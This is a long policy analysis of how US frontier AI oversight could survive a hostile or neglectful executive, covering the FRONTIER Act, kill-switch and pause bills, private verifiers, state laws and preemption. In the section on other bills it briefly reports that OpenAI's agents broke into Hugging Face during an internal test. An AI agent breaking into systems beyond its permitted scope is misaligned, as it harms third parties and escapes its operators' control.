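| One team | Two tested; two released untested after day 60 | Three tested; one released untested after day 90 | All four tested; the last waits until day 120 |
| No teams | All four released untested after day 60 | All four released untested after day 90 | None released |
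| Four teams, but the head ignores one company's model | That model released untested after day 60 | That model released untested after day 90 | That model blocked indefinitely |

An understaffed authority would do worse if models kept arriving. If it received 30 models a year and could test 12, automatic release would leave 60% untested. Under the blocking default, the queue would grow by 18 models a year, and a model submitted at the end of the first year would wait about 18 months.

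Congress could prevent much of this by providing enough money to test the models that need it, as Khan recommends. According to *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026), the center's $10 million for 2026 was a maximum, so the administration could spend less. The same funding package set a minimum of $55 million for other AI measurement work at the center's parent agency.

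The most serious objection to a blocking default, shown in the last row of the table, is that a hostile head could leave a disfavored company's application unanswered. The same head could clear a friendly company's model within days. Automatic release would prevent this kind of punishment, but the head could still favor an ally by letting its deadline pass to spare it an embarrassing test.

The default also determines who has a reason to sue. If the authority blocks a model by missing a deadline, the developer has an obvious financial injury and can afford lawyers. Customers may sue too. Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company, filed a federal lawsuit after export controls took Anthropic's models offline in June (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). If the default instead lets an untested model go on sale, hardly anyone can show an injury. Courts are therefore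 better at remedying abuse of a blocking default than neglect under automatic release.

Legal duties can't fix everything, because under *Norton* a judge could order the authority to decide but not to approve the model. A hostile head could respond by refusing approval. If the statute required written reasons, the company could challenge them, but it would lose more time. An extension followed by an expedited court order would limit both untested releases and indefinite blocking, provided the statute also specified what happens if the authority ignores the judge.

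Current proposals focus on keeping the government from doing too much. Under Anthropic's draft, only a federal judge could suspend a model, and only at the Commerce Department's request. Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* describes a plan to let companies challenge the government in court when it blocks a release. Neither account mentions a way to challenge the government for failing to act.

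Khan also warns that Congress could displace state AI laws years before the federal tests meant to replace them are ready. Congress could instead keep state laws in force until the authority has completed its first evaluations on time, and restore them if it later stops conducting them. Developers that want a single national standard would then have a reason to press a neglectful president to staff the authority.

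## What the bills before Congress would build

The most detailed frontier AI bill in Congress sets deadlines for its regulator, but nothing in it takes effect automatically if the regulator misses them. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill in July 2026 as H.R. 9925, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Two more members of each party joined them, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). The bill will lapse in January unless Congress passes it, and Trahan has announced changes.

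### Whom the FRONTIER Act covers and who would run it

The bill uses the usual threshold of 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. A developer's tier depends on its revenue and AI spending over the previous three years, and each tier adds duties to those of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Revenue | AI spending | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Publish a report on each new model; report serious safety incidents within 72 hours |
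| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; register; hire an auditor every year to check compliance |
| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Hire a licensed independent verification organization (IVO) to judge whether its safety measures are adequate |

The verifier would have to decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a generous estimate of the benefits could excuse a serious risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk as the risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The developer would also choose and pay its verifier, as factories in Gujarat did with their auditors before the audit trial, although the regulator would have to write rules on conflicts of interest.

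A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would write the rules, receive incident reports and license the verifiers. The commerce secretary would appoint this official without a Senate vote, and the bill sets no qualifications or fixed term. A supportive administration could fill the post in days, but a hostile one could just as quickly appoint an opponent of the law. Forgoing Senate confirmation gives up one of the few controls over appointments that are still legally secure after *Trump v. Slaughter*.

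The bill authorizes no money for the under secretary's work. Developers would pay fees, but only to cover the cost of registering them.

### What the under secretary could leave undone

Some of the bill would work without the under secretary. Developers would have to publish reports on their new models, and large developers would have to publish safety frameworks a year after enactment. The bill itself lists what these documents must contain, and a developer that ignored these requirements would risk a penalty of up to $1 million a day.

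The outside verification requirement might never take effect, because the largest developers would not have to hire a verifier until a year after the under secretary had licensed the first one able to take on a client. The under secretary could defensibly refuse every application, since the bill requires a finding that each part of an applicant's plan is "adequate to ensure" acceptable safety, and few honest evaluators would promise that. The under secretary could also leave applications undecided indefinitely, because the bill sets no deadline.

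Verification would be slow even under a diligent official. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, the licensing rules would be due on 28 August, along with rules on safety frameworks and on which changes to a model or framework count as significant. If the first verifier got its license that day, the largest developers would have until 28 August 2028 to hire one, and the verifier would have six months after that to submit a report. If everyone used all the time allowed, the first report would arrive in February 2029, after President Trump's term ends.

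A court could probably order the under secretary to issue the three rules, because the bill uses "shall" and sets a deadline. An organization that wanted to become a verifier might be the best plaintiff, since it would lose business until the rules were issued. But the court could not make the under secretary approve its application. Congress could fix this by starting the verification duty on a fixed date and letting any organization that meets criteria in the statute act as a verifier until the under secretary has licensed enough verifiers.

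The under secretary could raise the thresholds for computation, revenue and spending but could not lower them, even as developers learn to do more with less computation. The text does not make clear whether a later under secretary could reverse an increase. A hostile official who wanted to exempt most models would at least have to hold a public rulemaking and argue that the exempted models pose no catastrophic risk. The change would take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication, which leaves time for a lawsuit.

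State attorneys general are the bill's best defense against neglect. They could opt in to receive incident reports and verifiers' assessments, and could sue developers for penalties. But they would opt in under regulations that the under secretary "may" write but doesn't have to, so a hostile official could try to keep them out by writing none. The US attorney general could also freeze a state's lawsuit by filing a federal one over the same violations, then settle the federal case on easy terms.

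The preemption clause would make neglect more harmful. It would stop states from imposing new duties on developers covering outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risks. The *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names laws in California, New York and Illinois as targets. The clause would apply whether or not the federal system was working. If the under secretary licensed no verifiers, the largest developers would have no federal duty to hire one, and no state could create such a duty.

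Congress would at least learn that this had happened, because the Government Accountability Office would have to report every year on the number and capacity of licensed verifiers.

### From a verifier's warning to a shutdown

The table follows one possible use of the commerce secretary's power to halt a model, with everyone taking the time allowed.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 March | A verifier concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk |
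| 4 March | The verifier's 72 hours to refer the matter to the secretary run out |
| 5 March | The secretary chooses to act and serves a provisional order, which takes effect immediately |
| 8 March | Deadline for sending Congress the order and the reasons for it |
| 15 March | Deadline for the developer to request a hearing |
| 14 April | Deadline for the secretary's decision after the hearing |
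| 18 April | The secretary issues a final order, a day before the provisional one would lapse |
| 17 July | The final order lapses after 90 days unless the secretary renews it |

A provisional order requires only a preliminary judgment. The secretary must first warn the developer and give it a chance to fix the problem, unless the secretary states in writing that there is no time. For a final order, the secretary must set out the facts and reasons. If the Commerce Department has published relevant testing methods, the secretary must also apply them in a technical assessment, so a secretary who wants more discretion has a reason not to publish any.

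At the hearing, the secretary must share the evidence and show that it is adequate, although the secretary also chooses the hearing officer. Delay by the secretary helps the developer, because no final order can follow until the secretary decides the developer's case, and the provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. A developer that requested a hearing on the first day could shorten this to 37 days.

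Judges could not block a provisional order unless the developer raised a constitutional claim. The developer could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which would have to set a schedule within ten days of the filing. The order would stay in force during the case unless the judge suspended it. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and a willful violation could bring up to ten years in prison.

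These rules would have protected Anthropic much better in June 2026, when the Commerce Department took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline by letter. The secretary would have had to describe the danger, state what would end the restriction and notify Congress. But that shutdown lasted only 18 days, so it could have ended before the secretary's post-hearing decision was due. A hostile secretary could still ruin a product launch with a weak provisional order and let it lapse before a court examined the evidence.

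The definition of the danger is also loose. An imminent catastrophic risk is "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is a chance of future harm. A secretary could therefore argue that a risk is present today even if nobody expects an accident for years. Requiring evidence that serious harm is likely within a stated number of days or weeks would make it harder to use the power so broadly.

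The secretary could restrict access for "particular persons or categories of persons". This would allow a careful response, such as limiting a hacking tool to organizations that need it for defense, but it would also let a president's allies keep using a model the government had taken away from everyone else. The secretary would have to publish final orders, with redactions, but not provisional ones.

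The bill tries to stop officials from going around this process. An emergency order would be the only way for any part of the government, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, and a developer could sue over any attempt to do it another way. This protection depends on the government's stated reason. The June letter relied on export law, so a future secretary could cite foreign espionage instead of catastrophic risk and claim the limit does not apply.

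### What compels the secretary to act

Most of the secretary's duties in the emergency process begin after the secretary decides to act. The secretary must then explain the order, hold a hearing on request and lift the restrictions once the danger has passed. But the verifier refers the danger to the secretary only for "consideration", and the secretary has no deadline and does not have to explain inaction.

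Congress might not learn that the secretary had ignored a referral. The secretary would have to report twice a year on emergency orders, but the reports would not have to cover referrals that led to no order. State attorneys general who had opted in would also receive referrals, but they could not halt a model themselves. Congress could fix this by requiring the secretary to issue a written decision on every referral within, say, 14 days and send a copy to the relevant committees. This would not force the secretary to shut anything down.

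A related gap is that the under secretary has no clear power to order repairs for problems that fall short of an emergency. After a verifier recommends repairs, the developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or plans to do, and the verifier then gives an opinion on whether that is enough. If the verifier finds it inadequate, the developer has to report that opinion to the under secretary. One clause calls for rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action", but it appears among the provisions on licensing verifiers, and a developer would probably dispute a broader reading.

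The under secretary could, however, require a very large developer to undergo extra assessments at any time, which would be useful after an accident. But the bill does not limit the number of extra assessments, so a hostile official could keep ordering them until one produced a damaging result, much like the repeated attempts in Peterson's model. The verifiers would also depend on that official for their licenses.

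### The June draft and the November revisions

The FRONTIER Act, a July bill, grew out of a broader discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which Obernolte and Trahan released in June. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a draft that also covered workforce training, AI literacy and international standards. The draft would have authorized $100 million a year for the federal testing center, ten times its current budget, and given it special hiring powers. Congress would still have had to appropriate the money, but the draft was built on the premise that the government must be able to test models. The FRONTIER Act does not mention the center, so a secretary could halt a model without consulting the government's own testers.

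The July bill is stronger on rulemaking because it orders the under secretary to issue its main rules by a deadline. The June draft would have authorized the commerce secretary to set minimum quality standards, according to *Frequently Asked Questions Great American AI Act* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

The sponsors also dropped the June draft's protections for whistleblowers. *Congress moves at tech pace the frontier act*, a commentary on the bill, considers them the best part of the draft because they covered the whole industry and workers could not sign them away. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, a statement by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the July bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. This objection is slightly too strong, since any member of the public could confidentially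 report a serious safety incident to the under secretary. But an employee who did so could lose their job, and the under secretary would be required to review only developers' reports.

The June draft's preemption clause would have displaced a wider range of state laws, but only for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The July clause covers fewer subjects and has no end date. Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the narrower scope won over Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group. A permanent clause is riskier under a neglectful president, because Congress would need to pass another law, probably over a veto, to give the states their powers back.

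Trahan summarized further changes to her bill on 19 November in a release carried by Targeted News Service. The new version would preserve state laws that protect people more than the federal law does. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported ten days later that Trahan had not yet released the full text.

The revisions would replace the under secretary with an assistant secretary whom the Senate must confirm. From January, Democratic senators could reject a nominee who opposes the law. Feinstein's data also suggest that committees pay more attention to agencies whose leaders they confirm. Since the president could leave the post empty, the bill would need to name a career official to carry out the basic duties during a vacancy.

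The revisions would also allow corrective orders, which would fill the gap between a verifier's advice and an emergency shutdown. But a hostile official could use them to demand expensive repairs from one company while overlooking the same fault in another. Publishing each order and the standard behind it would make unequal treatment easier to prove.

Under the revisions, the government would assign evaluators instead of letting developers choose them. The Gujarat trial supports this change, but the full text will need to specify who assigns the evaluators and whether they are assigned at random.

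### Other bills

The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, would let the Department of Homeland Security order AI systems slowed or shut down after an incident. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the bill with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The bill covers systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train and, if the operator offers them to others, earned at least $500 million in the previous year. Companies would have to keep a working way to shut them down, which would be useful whoever was president.

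The bill might not have covered the Hugging Face breach, which began in an internal test with an unreleased model. It excludes incidents during structured testing and applies to systems that companies offer to others. It could also clash with the FRONTIER Act, which would make the commerce secretary's emergency orders the only way to stop a model over an imminent catastrophic risk. If Congress passed both, it would have to write an exception for Homeland Security. Otherwise, a developer could argue in court that the department's order was void.

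A narrower House Science Committee bill would authorize the federal testing center in statute. That could keep a president from abolishing the center by order, but it would not by itself protect the center's director or guarantee that the center tested American models.

A bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would create a mandatory evaluation program in the Energy Department and bar companies from deploying advanced models unless they take part. The department would start with some of the expertise it needs, because it runs national laboratories that have worked with dangerous technology. But a hostile energy secretary could delay a disfavored company by repeatedly demanding more material, and a neglectful one could ask for very little.

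Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar propose a pause that would last until an AI agency exists. A president who neglects an agency usually weakens regulation, but here neglect would prolong the pause, so companies that want to continue would need the president to help set up the agency. But a president could end the pause by opening an agency with a director and no testers. To prevent this, the pause would have to end only when the agency can do something specific, such as complete a set number of evaluations, and not just when it legally exists.

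Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy have outlined a bipartisan SAFE AI Act. Beyer had already joined Rep. Lori Trahan in September to press House leaders for immediate action (Trahan's office, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). An outline is hard to judge as a design because it lacks the bill's exact wording, and the FRONTIER Act's worst gaps come from individual words such as "may" and from the event that starts a deadline.

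| Proposal | Who would hold the main powers | Easiest way to neglect it | Easiest way to abuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| June draft | Commerce secretary, with a stronger testing center | Request or spend little of the money | Aim the center's tests at disfavored companies |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Commerce secretary and an under secretary the secretary appoints | License no verifiers and ignore warnings | Halt a model for up to 45 days before ordinary court review |
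| Trahan's November revisions | A Senate-confirmed assistant secretary | Leave the post empty, though stronger state laws would still apply | Order costly repairs from one company only |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Department of Homeland Security | Take no action after an incident | Order a longer shutdown than the incident justifies |
| House Science Committee bill | The federal testing center | Run few tests | Publish only the results that hurt a disfavored company |
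| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Energy Department | Ask developers for very little | Delay a release with repeated demands |
| Sanders-Casar pause | A future AI agency | Open an agency without testers, which ends the pause | Prolong the pause by refusing to open the agency |

### Prospects under a veto threat

Trump has resisted anything that could slow the AI industry, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), though AP also expects some skeptical Republicans to help Democrats. In February the White House told a Utah legislator that it was "categorically opposed" to a state bill that, like the FRONTIER Act, would require public safety plans and incident reports. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill then died in the state senate. This is only modest evidence that Trump would veto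 a federal version, because the Utah bill would have added another set of state rules, and in March the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

The July bill is attractive to Trump because it would displace several state laws and leave every major federal decision to people he can dismiss. The November revisions weaken both features, which would make the authority more durable but the president less willing to sign. But the July version might not pass a Democratic House. Lieu, who joins the party's leadership in January, has said he would reject a bill that stops states from setting higher standards. He is also drafting his own bill on testing, audits and disclosure.

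In a post for the Cato Institute, Londono argues for light-touch regulation. A hostile executive strengthens that argument in one respect, because an official cannot abuse a power that Congress never granted. The FRONTIER Act's publication duties are its least vulnerable part, since developers would have to meet them even if there were no under secretary. A law limited to those duties would be easier for Trump to sign and would give him less power to misuse.

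Such a law would still leave nobody with a proper power to stop a dangerous model. If it also left in place the export controls that Commerce used in June, the government would keep its most arbitrary power over frontier models. To restrain the government, Congress would have to limit that power as well as any new regulator.

Congress could improve the July bill without taking much power from the president. It could start the verification duty on a fixed date, require written answers to verifiers' warnings and let state attorneys general opt in without waiting for regulations. None of these changes would force the secretary to halt a model. Republican sponsors could accept them more easily than a Senate-confirmed regulator, and if the White House opposed written answers, it would have to explain why officials should be able to ignore warnings in private.

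## Proposals to place oversight outside the federal executive

Most of the bills before Congress would give their strongest powers to officials whom the president can dismiss. Some scholars, companies and state governments would instead give part of the oversight to private verifiers, the states or Congress's own staff. A hostile president would have less control over these bodies, but many would still need something from the federal government, such as a license, classified information or permission to enforce state law.

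### Three schemes for private verifiers

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that the government authorize private bodies to certify frontier developers that meet a high standard of care. Certification would be voluntary, and certified developers would be protected from tort lawsuits when customers misuse their models. Several certifiers could compete on price, methods and standards. Ball would regulate companies instead of individual models, so certifiers could also examine models used only internally.

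The exchange appeals to developers only if they fear lawsuits. Suppose a developer estimates a 2% chance each year of a $10 billion judgment over misuse. Its expected cost is $200 million, so it would pay $50 million for certification. If it estimates the chance at 0.2%, its expected cost is $20 million and it would not. Courts have decided too few such cases for anyone to know which figure is closer. The scheme could also leave victims without a claim against the company best able to pay.

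Ball's scheme would still work well if the president did nothing, because developers get no protection and courts keep hearing lawsuits when the government authorizes no certifiers. It would work less well if the president authorized certifiers that approve everyone, since developers would then escape liability without becoming safer. Ball includes safeguards against a race to the bottom, but they may be less effective if the government itself wants lax certifiers.

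Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose "regulatory markets". The government would set the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum accident rate, and developers would have to buy oversight from a licensed private regulator of their choice. Each regulator would choose its own methods and could lose its license if its clients missed the targets. Competition among regulators could produce better tests than government rules would. But the outcomes that matter most for frontier AI are rare disasters, so the government could take decades to find out which regulators were lax.

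In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a single body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that regulates US brokerage firms under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* describes a body funded mostly by industry, with a board that includes independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Developers would at first voluntarily submit models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could release it in the United States.

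The body would use benchmark scores to decide which models count as frontier models, and would update the benchmarks perhaps every quarter. A law that defines frontier models by computing power slowly weakens, and this approach would avoid that problem. It would also let the body decide whom it regulates, which is a lot of discretion for an organization funded by the largest developers.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted a federal agency that could block releases as soon as it was created, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). An AI standards body modeled on FINRA would need Congress to give it power over developers. Federal law requires most brokerage firms to join FINRA, so expulsion can end a firm's business. Without a similar law for AI, a developer could leave the standards body if it disliked a decision.

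### The case after *Slaughter*

For decades, people who feared political interference in regulation could propose an independent federal commission. Wilf-Townsend (2026), in *How Trump v. Slaughter Strengthens the Case for Third-Party AI Regulation*, argues that the Supreme Court has left them a choice between an agency the president controls and private regulators that are harder for the president to influence.

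The president can instruct an agency head every day but would deal with a private verifier mainly when the government grants or reviews its license. A license could last for years, and the law could require a formal process to revoke it. Private verifiers could also give the public a second expert opinion. When the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June, outsiders had to choose between evidence the government would not disclose and a rebuttal from a company with an obvious stake in the outcome.

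Wilf-Townsend thinks this should appeal to supporters of strict regulation too. If a few AI companies become national champions, a president may do them favors in return for support. A verifier whose license outlasts the president's term would have less reason to go along with those favors.

The argument is stronger against sudden abuse than against neglect or bad appointments. An official can refuse to license any verifiers, and under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the largest developers' verification duty would then never start. A president who opposed oversight could also give undemanding verifiers ten-year licenses, leaving a successor unable to replace them.

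Wilf-Townsend opposes complete independence because the public needs some control over such an important industry. Courts may also reject it. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a brokerage firm until the SEC had reviewed the decision. An AI verifier that could keep a model off the market would probably need similar government review, and the president could dismiss the reviewers.

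### Payment, secrecy and licenses

Private verifiers have a conflict of interest if the companies they judge pay them. In the Gujarat trial, auditors reported much more honestly under a system in which factories neither chose nor paid them. Credit-rating agencies, which were paid by the firms selling the securities they rated, contributed to the 2008 financial crisis. A weak AI verifier could be worse than none if its approval led customers and legislators to believe that a dangerous model was safe.

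FINRA tries to limit industry influence by giving public members more board seats than industry members. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy warn in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, a Council on Foreign Relations commentary, that this may not be enough, because the public members' interests can change over time. They also point out that no FINRA examination has produced a national security secret. An AI verifier's examinations soon would, and its access to every developer's unreleased models would make it a prime target for spies.

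A hostile president could use secrecy to control a private verifier while leaving its license intact. Officials could classify a finding that embarrassed an ally, or deny the verifier's staff the security clearances they need. Nguyen and colleagues propose deciding in advance what will be secret. Ratings would be unclassified and public, findings would be shared confidentially with the developer, and details about dangerous capabilities would be classified. An official who wanted to suppress a rating would then have to break a published rule.

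Their main remedy is to separate three jobs and pay for each differently.

| Job | Who would do it | Who would pay |
|---|---|---|
| Define what "safe" and "tested" mean | A standards group | Sources outside the AI industry |
| Build shared testing tools | An engineering body such as MLCommons, which runs AI benchmarks | AI developers |
| Evaluate the models | Public-interest institutions, such as the research organization RAND working with a civil liberties group | Multiyear commitments from developers, tied to guaranteed access to their models |

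Under this arrangement, a developer could pay for the test equipment without influencing the pass mark. It also could not quietly withdraw its money or models after a bad result, because one agreement would cover both.

Neutral funding for the standards may be hard to find. Congress could provide it, but the standards group would then depend on the annual budget, through which Congress defunded the Office of Technology Assessment. Foundations could pay, though some have close ties to AI companies or firm views about AI risk. RAND also does a lot of work for the federal government, so a president could threaten its other contracts. Separating the jobs makes it harder for one company or official to control the whole process, but each group remains open to pressure.

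States could reduce dependence on federal licenses by issuing their own. California passed two laws for this purpose in September 2026. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that AB 1405 requires anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with state law to register, starting in 2029. SB 813 creates a voluntary higher tier of state-approved independent verification organizations. Companies don't have to buy an audit, but having one can help reduce their liability for harm.

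Auditors in California may not review their own earlier work or take on work if a financial interest would likely impair their objectivity. Read literally, this could rule out any audit that the client pays for, but the law also regulates people who "sell" audits, so lawmakers evidently expected companies to buy them. An auditor also can't assign someone who was responsible for the same subject at the client in the past 12 months. That rule restricts moves from a developer to an auditor, but doesn't address the separate conflict of interest of an auditor who hopes for a later job at the developer.

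On 18 September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to put both laws into effect sooner, moving some deadlines up by about a year. He also gave experts two months to advise on stronger measures. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) lists verifiers stationed inside AI companies and an emergency shutoff for frontier models among the ideas. Newsom leaves office in January, and the next governor can revoke his order, so a state program can also lose its political support.

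### What happened to the White House's FINRA plan

Hassabis told Axios in July that his talks with the administration were going well and that he hoped to have the body running by the end of the year (Axios, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan for a regulator that would report to the SEC. According to Eastland and Cook's *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models*, the plan was partly a response to AI companies' complaints about the government's improvised restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI. Sam Altman and Elon Musk both praised Hassabis's proposal.

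Officials then circulated a draft executive order, which stalled. *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*, a Wall Street Journal report published by Hindustan Times, says that Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia each spoke to Trump to oppose the plan. They worried about who would run the body and whether it would concentrate power in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Trump did not agree to create it.

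All three critics had a commercial interest in the outcome, since Meta and Musk's company compete with the leading developers and Nvidia sells more chips when companies build models faster. But their objection has merit. The head of Cohere, a much smaller Canadian developer, also accused the large American companies of forming a "cartel" (The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Even Bessent told a House committee in September that large labs must not capture their regulators (Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*).

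An executive order would also have been a weak foundation, because it could not have required developers to join the body.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning their own organization without government oversight. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that they hope to launch it by early 2027. It would set standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The companies have not explained how it would enforce any of this.

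Competitors who agree on safety standards also risk breaking antitrust law, especially if they agree to slow down. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination of this kind. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission enforce the antitrust laws, and the president can dismiss the leaders of both. A president who disliked the new organization could therefore threaten it without new legislation. Congress could reduce this risk with a narrow exemption for agreements about safety tests, but the exemption would have to exclude agreements on prices or on keeping out smaller rivals.

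The White House chose the voluntary accord of 29 September instead. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports the dates the White House announced on 3 December. The six companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and will aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by 31 January. The companies will have auditors sooner than any federal bill could provide them, but they have no legal duty to keep the auditors or publish the audit findings.

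### State laws on frontier models

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework and follow it. All frontier model developers must publish a report on each new model and protect whistleblowers. They have 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a serious safety incident, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if people are in imminent danger. Only the state attorney general can sue for penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation.

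New York's RAISE Act imposes similar publication duties and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. It creates an AI office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of frontier developers' safety practices, as Wilf-Townsend notes. Connecticut is piloting a program in which state-approved verifiers assess AI systems.

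These laws cover what a neglectful president would be most likely to drop. If the federal testing center stopped publishing, developers would still have to issue their own reports, and California could still sue a company that hid an incident. The president can't dismiss a state attorney general or cut the office's budget.

State enforcers also have weaknesses. Many lack the technical staff to judge whether a developer's safety framework is adequate. They also have no right to see classified federal evidence, so California might learn that a model had been involved in a cyberattack without learning who used it. SB 53 relies heavily on what developers write about themselves, so a company could fully follow a poor safety framework without breaking that part of the law.

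### The fight over preemption

In May 2025, the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Seventeen Republican governors objected. In the Senate, a compromise that would have shortened the ban to five years collapsed, and on 1 July senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill. The vote shows that a Republican Congress would not accept a long ban with no federal rules to replace the state ones. The margin overstates support for state AI laws, because many senators joined the winning side once the compromise had failed.

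Trump tried to achieve part of this by executive order on 11 December 2025. The order did five main things:

- It created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws.
- It told the Commerce Department to list state laws it considered onerous.
- It threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with such laws.
- It asked the Federal Trade Commission and the Federal Communications Commission to consider federal standards that could override state ones.
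- It asked White House advisers to draft a preemption bill, which would spare state laws on some subjects, including child safety.

An executive order can't displace a state law by itself. The administration needs an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling that the state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with federal law. One possible argument is that state AI laws burden trade between states, but in 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a similar challenge to a California pork law, even though most of the affected farms were in other states. Companies can also argue that mandatory safety reports violate their freedom of speech. That argument might be stronger against a duty to publish opinions about risk than against a duty to report a specific incident.

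The lawsuit over Colorado's AI law has not settled these questions and would have been an imperfect test for the frontier laws anyway. Colorado's original law dealt mainly with discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending, and put duties on many ordinary businesses that use AI. SB 53 applies to a handful of developers and mostly requires them to disclose information.

Federal pressure can work without a court victory. Colorado weakened its law while the suit was pending, and Utah's safety bill died after the White House opposed it. A state that wants broadband money may decide that an AI law isn't worth the risk, even if it would probably win in court. States therefore provide a second source of enforcement that the federal government can weaken but can't easily remove all at once.

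Supporters of uniform rules have a reasonable case. A developer releases the same model in every state, so the strictest large state can in effect set national policy for people who never voted for its legislators. Complying with each state's definitions and deadlines also takes up safety staff's time. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed California's auditor laws because national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI supported the same laws but also asked Congress for mandatory national requirements.

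Differences between state rules probably add only modest costs so far, because the main duties in California and New York fall on companies that can easily afford two reporting systems. Costs would rise if Illinois, California and Connecticut each required a separate verifier to test the same model. States could avoid most of this duplication by accepting one another's approved verifiers.

The best argument against displacing state AI laws is that federal rules don't yet exist. CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks* quotes Newsom saying states have to do more "in the absence of federal leadership". If Congress displaced state laws now, it would replace enforceable rules with a plan that a hostile president might never carry out. The argument would be weaker if a working federal authority tested every frontier model and published the results, because additional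 state audits would then add less safety for the money.

Congress could keep both state and federal duties and let a developer satisfy a state duty by completing an equivalent federal one. The state duty would then matter only when the federal authority wasn't working. SB 53 already does this in a limited way by letting California's Office of Emergency Services accept certain federal incident-reporting rules in place of the state's.

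### Expertise for Congress and state attorneys general

Congress needs its own technical advice if it can't rely on the executive's. Asterisk recommends reviving the Office of Technology Assessment or creating a modern equivalent. The idea has some bipartisan support. About three years ago, Senators Ben Ray Luján, a Democrat, and Thom Tillis, a Republican, introduced a bill to revive the office, and R Street, a free-market think tank, has also argued for reviving it.

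Congress could reopen the office by funding it, because the law that created it is still in force. The president would have to sign the spending bill, but would have less reason to fight over a few dozen advisers in Congress than over a regulator. The old office mostly wrote long reports, so the new one would need different staff, who could read a developer's test results and ask why a test was missing. If Congress also wanted the office to test models, the office would need computing power and access to the models, both of which cost far more than advice.

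The Government Accountability Office is an easier place to start, because it already has a technology assessment team and many committees depend on its work. But AI work there could have to compete with every other request from Congress. A separate office could concentrate on AI but would be easier to close.

House Democrats have also considered a select committee on AI. The House can create one by majority vote, without the Senate or the president, and can give it subpoena power. In January 2023, the House voted 365 to 65 to create a select committee on competition with China. An AI committee could follow a single AI system across subjects now divided among separate committees, such as export controls, cyberattacks and consumer protection.

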